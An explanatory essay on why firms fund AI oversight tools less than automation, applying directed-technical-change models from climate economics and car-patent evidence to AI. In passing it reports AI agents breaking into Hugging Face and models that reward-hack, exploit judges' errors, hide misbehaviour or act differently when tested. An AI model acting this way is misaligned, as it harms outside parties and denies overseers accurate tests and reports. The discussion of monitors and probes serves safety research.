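# Economic incentives for building AI oversight tools rather than automation capabilities

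## Oversight tools, automation capabilities and who pays for them

AI oversight tools are methods and products for understanding, testing, monitoring or correcting artificial intelligence systems. Automation capabilities are an AI system's abilities to do tasks that employers now pay people to do, such as writing software or reviewing a contract. Companies like OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, work on both. Their researchers and computing power are limited, so assigning more to one leaves less for the other, although some research serves both.

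A company divides its effort between oversight tools and automation capabilities largely according to what it expects to earn from each. Whether customers, taxes, grants or legal rules can shift effort towards oversight therefore depends partly on who would pay for oversight tools, and why.

### The kinds of oversight tool

Engineers decide how a neural network learns but not what it learns. Neural networks are the type of program behind today's AI systems, and interpretability researchers study what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. A result from October 2026 suggests that the gap may be narrower than many researchers had thought. Earlier evidence had convinced much of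 the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons (a network's basic computing units), which would make networks very hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, now estimates from preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles", the units he counts, have one main job. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but overstated in some ways, and warns in particular that the 90% and an older figure of 1.7% don't measure the same thing.

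Evaluation means testing what a system can do and how it tends to behave. Tendencies are harder to test than capabilities. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* acknowledges that current tests of whether a model is "aligned" (pursues what its developers intend) look at relatively superficial properties. Those tests may be adequate for a chatbot but fail for a system that acts on its own in situations nobody foresaw. In November 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI checking the company's alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will assess how well those tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). They will also see raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before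 it answers.

Monitoring means checking a system while it runs. One method uses another AI model to read all of the system's inputs and outputs. Another attaches a small classifier, called a probe, to the network's internal signals. Anthropic likes probes because a model has difficulty controlling its own internal signals, but warns that a probe trained on artificial examples may miss real cases of what it is meant to detect. Probes and related techniques already have paying customers. The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses interpretability in production to detect personal data in text in several languages, according to Goodfire staff in an interview summarized in Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*.

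The last kind of tool, scalable oversight, is meant for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, a problem that gets worse as AI improves. Developers train models by having judges reward good answers, which pushes the models towards whatever the judges rate highly. If the judges' errors are random, a model has little to exploit. But if the errors are systematic and the model can predict them, it will earn the most reward by giving answers that look right to the judges, including answers that it "knows" to be wrong. Anthropic compares this to a student who has worked out the errors of a less intelligent teacher.

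Researchers have two main approaches. One is to give the judges AI assistants, use the improved judgements to train better assistants, and repeat. The other is to train a strong model on weak supervision and hope that it learns the task rather than the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023, when they trained GPT-4 on supervision from the much weaker GPT-2.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation group METR, spent six days in all on site investigating. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated well below those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these assistants' reports were often wrong, overconfident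 or hard to understand (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). The volume of evidence strained the researchers' tools, even though it is an easier problem than investigating agents with superhuman cunning.

### How automation capabilities earn money

A provider, the company that builds a general model, sells access to it by subscription or by amount of use. Downstream firms build products on the model and charge their own customers. A provider that charges by use is paid for inference, which means running the trained model on new material, so it earns more with each additional task. Customers can compare the bill with the salary they save or the delay they avoid.

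This kind of ability is also fairly easy to show, which helps the seller. Kimi K3, an open model from China, led a test of automated workflows across business software with a score of 53%, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The article also gives the model's rank in a contest on tasks common in finance, healthcare and law. These results at least let a buyer see what the model can do, though a score of 53% leaves plenty of work for people.

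In May 2026 Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, was seeking a valuation of $11 billion. Goodfire, which explains what models are doing, was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Baseten was therefore seeking nearly nine times Goodfire's valuation. That ratio is only a rough guide, because valuations are guesses about future income and some of Newcomer's sources doubt that inference companies can make good margins.

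### Who pays for oversight, and what each payer wants

AI developers are the most immediate customers for oversight tools. They want to find faults in their models, preferably before users do, and to have evidence to show outsiders. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'* reported that Anthropic took part in Goodfire's April 2025 funding round, Anthropic's first investment in another start-up. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the study of models' internal mechanisms "among the best bets" for making them understandable and steerable. Anthropic contributed only $1 million of the $50 million, according to IT之家. OpenAI's interest grew after its security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* describes several conversations between Goodfire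 and OpenAI's leaders that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand what their AI had done.

Developers still have to weigh oversight spending against their other plans. When Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, it said it would use the money for interpretability and alignment research, as well as new AI systems, more computing power and international expansion. Anthropic's list of recommended research includes many directions that it would like someone to pursue but lacks the capacity to fund.

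Business customers want a product that works and does not get them into trouble. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises a 58% cut in a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements), at about a ninetieth of the cost per intervention of using another language model as the judge. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they show that the vendor thinks customers will pay for reliability.

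Governments need to know what AI systems can do in order to protect the public. They can pay for tests directly, and they are the natural partner for some of them. Anthropic recommends that work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons capabilities take place in secured laboratories in coordination with governments. Governments can also press developers to pay. OpenAI presented its outside assessments of November 2026 as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

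An insurer that covers companies against losses from AI failures wants to know which customers are likely to make a claim and how large the claim will be. A test is useful to the insurer only if it helps it predict claims and set better premiums, however much the test reveals about neural networks.

Philanthropists can fund work that benefits people who will never pay for it. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows how such a funder may reason. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The comparison counts gains in income and health across society, regardless of who collects the revenue.

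An evaluator that takes no money from a developer is still not fully independent, because only the developer can give it access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and the agreement bars publication of results about internal-only models. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI declined.

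### Protecting the buyer and protecting everyone else

These payers differ most in whose losses a tool prevents. Rakuten has an obvious reason to catch personal data before it leaks, because its own customers and regulators would hold it responsible. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. A missed problem could hurt OpenAI, but also anyone whose computers the model can reach.

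The same technique can produce tools in either group. A probe might search a model's internal signals for a customer's telephone number or for a plan to break into a stranger's server. A retailer will pay for the first search but has much less reason to pay for the second, even if the two cost the same to build.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and so doesn't affect the decider's profit. In the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion by agents that OpenAI was responsible for containing. Courts and bad publicity can make the developer bear some of the cost of harming others, though only after the event and perhaps only in part. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro reports.

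Oversight research also has features of a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which its maker cannot easily withhold from people who do not pay. For example, Goodfire published Cammarata's findings, so a rival laboratory can use them to inspect its own models without paying Goodfire. Goodfire may still gain reputation and customers from the work.

Appropriability is the share of an invention's value that its inventor collects. It was the deciding issue in the failed sale of Goodfire. An OpenAI executive reportedly proposed a price of more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's February valuation, but the two sides reached no deal. According to IT之家, Goodfire's management thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Selling to several developers lets Goodfire collect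 from each of them, but not from the other people whom safer models would protect.

Gaps like these can affect what gets invented as well as who profits. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites work by the economist Daron Acemoglu showing that externalities and unequal profit margins can steer innovation away from what would serve society best.

### Differential technological development

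The proposal to steer technology towards protection predates the current AI industry. Differential technological development is a strategy in which societies try to delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones (Wikipedia, *Differential technological development*, 2006). Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with articulating the idea. The practice may be much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make attack impractical.

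In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep useful and harmful techniques apart for long. They lie so close together, he wrote, that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that attempts to separate military science from open science succeeded for perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that if AI is about to transform society, having the protective technology even a few years before the dangerous one could be very valuable.

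Protection may also be harder to speed up, because researchers will struggle to improve a safeguard quickly if they cannot tell whether it has improved. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour.

Growth theory offers an optimistic answer. Clancy describes models by Jones (2016) and Aschenbrenner (2020) in which inventors choose between conventional technology and safety technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, while survival remains just as valuable. Under fairly standard assumptions, a society that gets rich enough therefore shifts its effort towards safety, and the shift is larger the faster the value of extra consumption falls. Health research has taken a growing share of all research, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental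 rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. Both trends are consistent with the models, though they are only correlations.

But neither of those examples shows a company choosing to pay for the safety of strangers. Health research leads to treatments that patients want for themselves, and companies bear compliance costs because the law requires it. A richer society may well want more protection from AI, and an AI developer may want it too, but a developer that puts oversight ahead of automation bears the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. Differential technological development prescribes an order for building technologies but does not explain why a profit-seeking firm would follow it.

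## How expected profit directs research

Directed technical change is the economic theory of how firms choose what to invent. According to the theory, research goes to whichever kind of technology has the highest expected profit, so a policy that changes those profits can change what firms invent. Economists first used the theory to explain wages and later applied it to climate policy. The climate version addresses what would make profit-seeking firms change which technologies they develop, a question that differential technological development leaves open.

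### Prices and market size

An inventor earns more from a new machine if users will pay more for it or if there are more users. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, calls these the price effect and the market size effect. The price effect draws research towards technologies whose output is scarce and therefore expensive, while the market size effect draws it towards technologies that many people will use. These effects often conflict, because plentiful goods tend to be cheap.

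Take two groups of workers, graduates and non-graduates, each using its own kind of machine to make its own kind of good. A firm designs a machine once and can then sell it to every worker who has a use for it, so its profit grows with the number of those workers. Profit also grows with the price of the good, since a worker whose output sells for more will buy more machines. Dividing the profit on a graduates' machine by the profit on a non-graduates' machine gives

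relative profit = (relative price)^(1/(1 − α)) × (relative number of workers)

where "relative" means the graduates' figure divided by the non-graduates' figure, and α is the share of each good's revenue that pays for machines. If α is one third, the exponent on price is 1.5, and a price 10% higher raises profit by about 15%.

But the price depends on the number of workers. More graduates make more of the graduates' good, which lowers its price. How far the price falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily buyers replace one good with the other. When the relative price of a good rises by 1%, buyers cut the relative quantity they buy by about ε%. If ε is above one, the goods are substitutes, and buyers spend less on the one that has become more expensive. If ε is below one, they are complements, like printers and ink, and buyers spend more on the more expensive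 one because they can't easily do without it.

Suppose the number of graduates doubles relative to non-graduates while technology stays the same, and α is one third. With ε at 3, the relative price of the graduates' good has to fall by 18% for buyers to take the extra output. The price term in the formula falls to 0.74 of its old value, the market size term doubles, and relative profit rises by 49%. With ε at 0.5, the relative price has to halve. The price term falls to 0.35 of its old value, and relative profit drops by 29% even though the machine has twice as many potential users.

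In general, with technology unchanged, relative profit moves in proportion to

(relative number of workers)^((σ − 1)/σ), where σ = 1 + (1 − α)(ε − 1)

σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of worker, and it is above one exactly when ε is. So the market size effect is larger than the price effect when the goods are substitutes and smaller when they are complements.

The theory may explain why graduates' pay advantage grew in the late twentieth century as their supply grew, even though a larger supply would normally reduce it. In Acemoglu's account, the growing number of graduates made it more profitable to invent things for them to use, and those inventions raised the demand for graduates. In the long run, this effect can outweigh the usual downward effect of supply on pay if the elasticity is high enough.

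Scarcity alone therefore does not attract research. When good oversight of AI is scarce, it is reasonable to expect someone to make a large profit by supplying it only if buyers find it hard to do without.

### Clean and dirty technology

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) applied the theory to climate policy and added the effect of past research. In their model, an economy makes its final output from two inputs, one produced by clean machines and the other by dirty machines, which damage the environment. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses a sector and is then randomly assigned a machine in it. Her probability of improving the machine depends on the sector. A success raises the machine's quality by a fixed proportion and gives her a one-period patent on it.

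Because the improvement is proportional, a success adds more where the machines are already good. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as building "on the shoulders of giants". Relative profit, now meaning the expected profit from clean research divided by that from dirty research, has four terms:

relative profit = (relative research productivity) × (relative price)^(1/(1 − α)) × (relative employment) × (relative past progress)

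Research productivity is the probability of success. Employment represents market size because workers use the machines. Past progress is the average quality of the sector's machines at the end of the previous period.

The formula becomes much simpler once prices and employment have adjusted. Workers can move between the sectors, so both sectors pay the same wage, and the one with worse machines has to charge more for its output. In the model the relative price equals relative past progress to the power of −(1 − α). Raising that to the power 1/(1 − α), as the formula requires, gives exactly one divided by relative past progress. The price term and the past progress term therefore cancel, leaving research productivity and market size. Market size works out as relative past progress to the power of −φ. So, if one leaves out the progress made during the current period,

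relative profit = (relative research productivity) × (relative past progress)^(−φ), where φ = (1 − α)(1 − ε)

When the inputs are substitutes, φ is negative and the exponent −φ is positive, so the more advanced sector is more profitable to work in. Scientists go there and its lead grows, which gives later scientists more reason to follow. This is path dependence, the tendency of research to continue where past research has made progress. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that dirty technology starts well ahead. Without intervention, every scientist then works on dirty technology in every period, and pollution eventually damages the environment beyond recovery.

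When the inputs are complements, research goes first to the sector that is behind. Once that sector catches up, scientists work in both, and they end up split evenly between the two if research is equally productive in each.

Scientists' expectations about each other can also matter. If ε is high enough (above 2.5 when α is one third) and the sectors are almost level, each scientist does best by choosing the sector the others choose, so either sector could end up with all of them.

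The theory has some empirical support. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) finds ample evidence that innovation responds to incentives such as higher fuel and energy prices.

### What a tax does and what a subsidy does

Markets fail in three ways in the climate model. Producers of the dirty input ignore the harm they do to the environment. Scientists ignore the value of their discoveries to later scientists, who will build on them after the patent expires. Patent holders charge too much for machines, which the government corrects by subsidizing their use. The best policy addresses the first two problems with a carbon tax to reduce current harm and a research subsidy to direct future technology.

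A tax alone could both reduce dirty production and redirect research, since lower dirty production makes dirty research less profitable. But the tax would have to be higher than the current harm justifies, and people would give up more consumption than they need to. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with ε at 10 and future welfare discounted at 1.5% a year, a tax without a research subsidy has to start 40 times higher than a tax with one. The overall loss from relying on the tax alone is more modest, equivalent to between 1% and about 3% of consumption in the four cases that Acemoglu and colleagues calculate.

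In the profit formula, a subsidy worth a share q of profits multiplies the relative profit of clean research by (1 + q), and a tax at rate τ on the dirty input multiplies it by (1 + τ)^ε. Suppose clean technology has reached a quarter of the level of dirty technology, α is one third, ε is 3, and research productivity is equal in both. The relative profit of clean research is then about 0.16. To make clean research equally attractive, the government could pay a subsidy of about 535% of profits or charge a tax of about 85%. With a tax of 20%, a subsidy of about 267% would be enough. These rates show only how strong each instrument is, not what the best policy would be.

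The tax has much less effect when the inputs are complements. A 20% tax raises the relative profit of clean research by 73% if ε is 3, but by only 10% if ε is 0.5.

If clean and dirty inputs are substitutes, a rise in the cost of a resource that dirty producers use, such as oil, makes clean research more profitable. In one version of the model, all research eventually moves to the clean sector without any policy as the resource runs out. If the inputs are complements, the higher cost makes dirty research more profitable, because buyers keep buying the dirty input and spend more on it. A tax avoids this problem because the government collects the extra spending.

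### When the subsidy can end

A subsidy that moves scientists into the clean sector also makes that sector more advanced. If clean and dirty inputs are substitutes, clean research will eventually be more profitable than dirty research without help, and the government can end the subsidy. This may not be enough to save the environment, because pollution comes from dirty production rather than dirty research.

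Acemoglu and colleagues find that the effect of a temporary subsidy depends on how easily the clean input can replace the dirty one. They call the inputs strong substitutes if the elasticity of substitution, ε, is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is one third. Buyers then move to the clean input fast enough to stop dirty production from growing in the long run, and a temporary subsidy prevents environmental disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition.

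When ε is between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy still shifts research permanently, but dirty production keeps growing, so preventing disaster requires permanent regulation. Dirty production grows because clean technology makes the whole economy more productive, and some of the extra output goes into machines for the dirty sector. For example, if ε is 1.2 and clean technology improves by 2% a year, dirty production grows by about 0.4% a year indefinitely.

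If the clean and dirty sectors' outputs are complements, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on which sector scientists choose to work in. Total output cannot keep growing unless dirty production grows too, so the only way to avoid disaster in the model is to stop growth.

All these results concern a clean technology that can replace the dirty one, as a wind farm can replace a coal plant. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that makes existing machines less polluting, as a filter on a chimney does. A better filter does not displace the coal plant, so the market never sustains this research on its own. The subsidy therefore has to be permanent, and it lowers long-run growth by drawing scientists away from work on productivity. The paper also mentions inventions that would reduce the damage for everyone at once, such as some forms of geoengineering. These are pure public goods,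 and without policy nobody in the model researches them.

### The cost of waiting

If research builds on itself, starting later means closing a larger gap. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the short-run cost of switching to clean research as the number of periods the economy then needs to reach the output it would otherwise have reached in one. With α at one third, ε at 3 and progress of 10% per five-year period, close to the 2% a year that they assume, their formula gives five periods if dirty technology has a fourfold lead. If the government waits until the lead is eightfold, the result is ten periods.

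An eightfold lead also requires a larger subsidy, 1,500% of profits compared with about 535% for the fourfold lead in the earlier example.

The welfare loss from delay depends heavily on the assumptions. With ε at 10 and a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay reduces welfare as much as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption, and a thirty-year delay as much as a 16.5% cut. With ε at 3 and a discount rate of 1.5%, the equivalent cuts are 0.04% and 0.2%. The case for acting at once is therefore strongest when the technologies are close substitutes and the government gives great weight to the distant future.

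Production can take a long time to follow research. In the simulations with the low discount rate, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately, whether ε is 10 or 3. The clean sector then takes 30 years to supply 90% of inputs if ε is 10, and more than 100 years if ε is 3.

The model also makes it too easy for scientists to change fields. *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?* (Nowzohour, 2021) adds a penalty for scientists who have just moved to the clean sector. The penalty makes them less likely to succeed at first, and it grows with the number who move at once. The move then takes around 15 years under the best policy, compared with five in the original model.

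Nowzohour finds that the tax and the subsidy have to be higher at the start when scientists are slower to adjust. The original subsidy is only just large enough to persuade scientists to move. With a penalty for changing fields, they stay put, the dirty sector's lead grows, and the policy fails completely. A government that is unsure how hard it is for scientists to change fields should therefore err on the side of doing too much. I would treat the exact figures with caution, but the reason for front-loading the policy does not depend on them.

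Other economists have changed other parts of the model and reached different policy conclusions. Nowzohour recounts that Mattauch, Creutzig and Edenhofer replaced deliberate research with learning by doing and found that policy had to be permanent. Greaker and Heggedal assumed that patents last forever. Inventors then have a reason to consider future carbon taxes, which makes the research subsidy less important.

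### Oversight and automation as the two sectors

These models are about workers and pollution, so applying them to AI oversight is an interpretation. Here, oversight tools correspond to clean technology and automation capabilities to dirty technology. A company that uses AI buys both automated work and assurance that the work is right and the system is under control. Past progress in each corresponds to how good the tools for supplying it have become.

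Suppose research is equally productive in oversight and automation, and oversight technology is at a quarter of automation's level. Nobody has measured this ratio, so the quarter is only an illustration. With α at one third, the formula's results differ greatly between substitutes and complements.

| Oversight divided by automation | Substitutes (ε = 3) | Complements (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.52 | 2.52 |
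| Quantity bought | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Total spending | 0.16 | 1.59 |
| Expected profit from research | 0.16 | 1.59 |

A researcher who chooses oversight can expect to make about a sixth of what she would in automation if oversight and automation are substitutes, but 59% more than in automation if they are complements.

In both columns, oversight costs about two and a half times as much as automation because the tools for producing it are worse. When the two are substitutes, most buyers decide they can manage without much oversight at that price, and they buy only a sixteenth as much of it as of automation. When the two are complements, automation is of little use without oversight, so buyers purchase 63% as much oversight as automation despite the higher price, and they spend more on oversight in total than on automation. Research goes where buyers spend more, which is automation in the first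 case and oversight in the second.

Leaving out the current period's progress makes little difference. At 10% progress per period, including it would change either profit figure by at most 14%, and neither would cross one, where the two kinds of research are equally profitable.

If automation's lead over oversight doubles from fourfold to eightfold, the relative profit of oversight research falls from 0.16 to 0.06 when the two are substitutes, so the shortage of oversight perpetuates itself. When they are complements, the relative profit rises from 1.59 to 2, and the shortage corrects itself.

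Verification means checking whether an AI system did what was intended. Whether it complements automation probably depends on the buyer. A company that uses AI agents to draft internal memos can save money by checking fewer of them, while a hospital may be unable to use an AI diagnosis until somebody has confirmed it. Verification could also become more of a complement to automation as AI systems do more work.

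The climate model's pessimistic result for complements does not directly apply to AI, because harm in that model depends on the amount of dirty production, while harm from AI plausibly also depends on how well people supervise it. If oversight and automation are complements, they would eventually improve at the same rate. That might still be too little oversight, because if each automated task carried the same small risk, total risk would grow with the number of tasks.

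I doubt the comparison mainly because many oversight tools are more like the chimney filter than the wind farm. A monitor that stops an agent from breaking into a stranger's computer makes an existing AI system less dangerous, but it does not do the agent's job. If the agent's owner gains nothing from the monitor, spending on it won't rise however scarce it is, and the encouraging column of the table does not apply. A few years of grants would be unlikely to create a self-sustaining market for such tools. Somebody would have to keep funding them, or the law would have to make the harm expensive for the company that causes it.

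### What the theory assumes

The climate model has two sectors, and progress in one does not help the other. That is fairly realistic for energy, where a better coal furnace does little to improve solar panels. Acemoglu and colleagues say their results survive some sharing of knowledge, provided the clean sector can keep advancing by itself once it is far enough ahead. In AI, oversight and automation may share much more knowledge, since a method for diagnosing why a model fails can also help engineers build a more capable one. A subsidy for oversight might then speed up automation as well.

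If the number of scientists is fixed, each one who moves to oversight leaves one fewer working on automation. But AI companies can hire from other fields and increasingly use AI systems to do research. If the supply of researchers can grow, a grant for oversight need not slow automation.

The economic model also assumes that each inventor holds a patent on one machine and is too small to affect prices. In contrast, a few large companies dominate frontier AI, and they develop oversight tools alongside the models those tools supervise. Selling both could strengthen a company's incentive to build oversight tools, because customers who trust its model are more likely to buy it. It could also weaken the incentive if better tools would reveal faults that the company would rather not publicize.

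Finally, everyone in the model knows the price and quality of what they are buying. A scientist can work out what an improvement will earn, and a buyer can see that a machine has improved. Both are much harder with oversight tools. A monitor that reports no problems may be watching a safe system, or it may be missing the problems in an unsafe one. If buyers can't tell a good monitor from a bad one, they have no reason to pay more for the good one, and an inventor who improves a monitor earns nothing extra.

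## Evidence that incentives redirect research

Economists have tested the theory mostly in markets such as fuel, cars and medicines, where buyers see prices and regulators can test products. Their studies measure how far research shifts when a price, a market or a rule changes, and sometimes how quickly. None of the studies below measures AI research, so their relevance to oversight tools depends on how closely AI resembles the industries studied.

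### Fuel prices and car patents

The car industry fits the climate model well, because an electric car can replace a petrol car and many of the same companies work on both. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) counts patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on the internal combustion engine as dirty. It uses records from 80 patent offices but keeps only inventions patented in all three main markets (the United States, Europe and Japan), which screens out most trivial ones. This leaves 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents. The main estimates cover 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

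Oil prices are much the same everywhere, so a study using them alone might not separate their effect from that of other changes in the same year. Aghion and colleagues instead used differences in fuel taxes between countries and in how much each company depended on each country. If a company had filed two thirds of its earlier patents in the United States and one third in Germany, they gave American fuel prices twice the weight of German ones, before adjusting for the size of each economy. They set the weights using data from before 1986, so a company's later research could not affect them.

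Aghion and colleagues found that a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones the following year. The clean estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 18%. A 10% higher fuel tax was associated with 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones. They expected the tax effect to be smaller because tax is only part of the price drivers respond to.

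The result for clean patents also depends on the statistical method. Under one common alternative, the effect of fuel prices on clean patents is too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero, while the effect on dirty patents is implausibly large. Aghion and colleagues distrust that method because it rules out path dependence, which is feedback from a company's past patents to its later research.

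They found a good deal of path dependence. Companies with a 10% larger stock of clean patents went on to file about 3% more clean patents, and those with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents filed over 5% more dirty ones. Companies also filed more clean patents if their inventors worked in countries where other companies had done a lot of clean research. More surprisingly, experience with dirty technology also led to slightly more clean patents, though its effect on dirty patents was four times as strong.

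Aghion and colleagues then used their estimates to project research beyond 2005. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% increase in fuel prices brought the date forward to 2020. When they removed path dependence from the projection, the same increase had a much smaller effect, because new clean patents no longer led to further ones.

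Path dependence probably exists in AI too, since a researcher who has spent years on interpretability is better placed to make the next advance in it. But it would be hard to measure by counting patents. Carmakers patent what they invent because they regard patents as effective protection against imitation. AI developers publish much of their oversight research, as Goodfire did with Cammarata's findings, and can keep the rest secret, so a patent count would miss it. The number of staff or the amount of computing power devoted to oversight and to automation would be a better measure, but only the developers have those figures.

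### When research makes the dirty technology cleaner

Some of the dirty patents were for engines that burn less fuel, and Aghion and colleagues call these patents "grey". They are the car industry's closest equivalent to the chimney filter, and therefore to many oversight tools.

Fuel prices had a weaker effect on grey patents. A 10% higher price went with about 3% more of them, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero effect. In theory, the effect could go either way, because expensive fuel makes efficient engines more attractive relative to inefficient ones but also makes all petrol cars less attractive relative to electric ones.

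Public research spending showed the opposite pattern. Aghion and colleagues found no effect on clean patents, but a 10% increase in spending was associated with 0.8% more grey patents. They point out that most of the money was for energy efficiency, so the result is weak evidence of what a subsidy for electric cars would have done. It does suggest that public money can increase research on making an existing technology less harmful.

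Even so, grey inventions have a commercial advantage that many oversight tools lack, because the driver of an efficient car saves money on fuel whether or not she cares about the climate. The price response could therefore be weaker still for tools that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

### Rules as well as prices

Governments also directly limit the average emissions of the cars each manufacturer sells. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, tested these emissions standards alongside fuel taxes, using car patents from 2000 to 2016. They measured a standard by how fast manufacturers would have to cut emissions to meet it. If cars emit 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average and the law requires 130 in four years, the standard counts as 5 grams a year. If cars already emit 125, it counts as zero.

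On this measure, standards strongly increased research on electric and hydrogen vehicles. Taxes also had an effect, though a less robust one. Two earlier studies had found no effect of standards on clean patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh explain that the average company already met the standard in most of the years those studies covered, and that the studies recorded only the level of the limit, not how far companies were from it or how soon it would apply.

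This carries over to AI fairly directly. A law that requires the tests developers already run would give them little reason to invent better ones, but a demanding requirement announced several years ahead might encourage them to. Such a requirement would be hard to write. A regulator can express a car standard in grams per kilometre, but there is no comparable unit for how well a company supervises its AI.

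Even with such a unit, companies find ways around the rule. Rozendaal and Vollebergh cite evidence that European manufacturers made cars perform better in the laboratory than on the road, and that Japanese manufacturers made cars heavier because heavier cars faced looser limits. AI developers would have similar opportunities, and an AI system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

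Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no evidence that taxes or standards reduced dirty research in the car industry from 2000 to 2016, although higher pre-tax fuel prices did. If AI is similar, rules that favour oversight could produce more oversight research without slowing automation. Whether that is enough depends on whether the danger comes from too little oversight or from automation advancing too fast.

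A rule can also change research at companies it does not cover. In *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, Gessner finds that emission standards for carmakers changed what their suppliers worked on and led carmakers to take on new suppliers that were already innovative. By analogy, an oversight requirement for large AI developers could create customers for specialists such as Goodfire.

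Two other studies, both reviewed by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, have especially clear comparison groups. The European Union's carbon market covers only industrial plants above a certain size. Calel and Dechezleprêtre compared companies with plants above that size to similar companies without them, and found that the carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by about 30%. AI rules often have thresholds too, but a similar comparison would be much weaker because only a few companies build the largest models, and those companies differ considerably.

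Dugoua studied the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that has restricted ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs since 1989. Patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400% relative to patents on similar molecules that the treaty did not affect. The first version of the treaty was modest, but the substitutes it encouraged made later cuts cheaper, and governments then agreed to stricter limits. A modest early AI rule could work the same way if it led to cheaper oversight tools. But nobody can yet establish whether an AI system is under control as confidently as a chemist can establish whether a refrigerator contains CFCs.

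When buyers care about a harm, their choices can partly substitute for government policy. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report a study of the car industry by Aghion, Bénabou, Martin and Roulet, who found that companies did more clean research when consumers valued the environment more, particularly where competition was strong. Between 1998–2002 and 2008–2012, the combined rise in environmental concern and competition had the same effect as a 40% increase in fuel prices. However, buyers of AI can't check oversight as easily as car buyers can see whether a car is electric.

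### How long research takes to respond

The oldest estimate comes from the economist David Popp. He used American patent applications from 1970 to 1994 to compare the price of energy with the share of all patents in each of eleven energy technologies, including solar panels, fuel cells and heat pumps. According to Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, a 10% higher energy price raised a technology's share by 0.3% to 0.6% at first and by 3.5% in the long run. More than half of the full effect came within five years.

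Popp's design is weaker than the one Aghion and colleagues used later. All eleven technologies faced the same energy price each year, so he could not separate the price's effect from that of other economic changes. Later studies of 17 and 26 rich countries nevertheless found similar short-run effects.

The timing is harder to determine in the car industry. Aghion and colleagues tested fuel prices from the same year and from one, two and three years earlier. In each case, a 10% higher price was associated with about 9% to 11% more clean patents. Fuel prices change slowly from year to year, so the data cannot show which year's price a company was responding to.

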